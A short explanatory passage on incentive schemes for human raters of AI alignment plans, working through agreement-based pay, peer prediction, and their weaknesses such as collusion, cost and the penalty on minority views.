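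Another approach is to pay raters so that honesty is profitable. This is easy when the right answer eventually becomes known, but for many alignment plans a rating can only be compared with other ratings.

Paying raters to agree is the simplest scheme, and it produces conformity. Suppose two raters judge whether plans are sound or flawed, and each finds a flaw in 20% of them. When one finds a flaw, the other also finds one 40% of the time. If each gets $10 when they agree, a rater who has found a flaw can expect $4 for reporting it and $6 for calling the plan sound, assuming the other rater reports honestly. If both call every plan sound without reading any, they each get $10 every time.

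Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays a rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's. In one later version, raters get $10 when they agree on the same plan and lose $10 when one rater's verdict on a plan matches the other's on a different plan. The deduction removes the reward for giving the most common answer. A rater who finds a flaw and reports it now has a 40% chance of gaining $10 and a 20% chance of losing $10, so the expected payment is $2. If the rater called the plan sound instead, the chances would be 60% and 80%, for an expected loss of $2.

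Averaged over all plans, the payment to two honest raters is

$10 × (p_o − p_e) = $10 × (0.76 − 0.68) = $0.80

where p_o and p_e are the agreement rates from the formula for Cohen's kappa. Someone who calls every plan sound earns nothing on average.

The weakness is that the raters can be rewarded for agreeing about something other than quality. If half the plans were well written, and both raters reported only whether each plan was well written and always agreed, they would earn an average of $5. Each rater does best by reporting honestly if the other does too, but other arrangements can pay more.

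The payments also have to be very large to make careful work worthwhile. If an expert who earns $200 an hour takes an hour to read a plan, the $10 stake would have to be $2,500 for the average bonus to cover that time. Even that bonus would be small to an employee whose share value depends on a model's release, and two employees with the same interest could earn it by agreeing with each other.

Peer prediction can penalize honest raters who hold minority views. Suppose theorists and empirical researchers each approve half of the plans, but empirical researchers approve only 30% of the plans that theorists approve. A theorist paired with an empirical researcher then loses $2 on average by honestly reporting approval. Pairing raters from the same school of thought avoids this, but it also rewards them for any preference their school shares.
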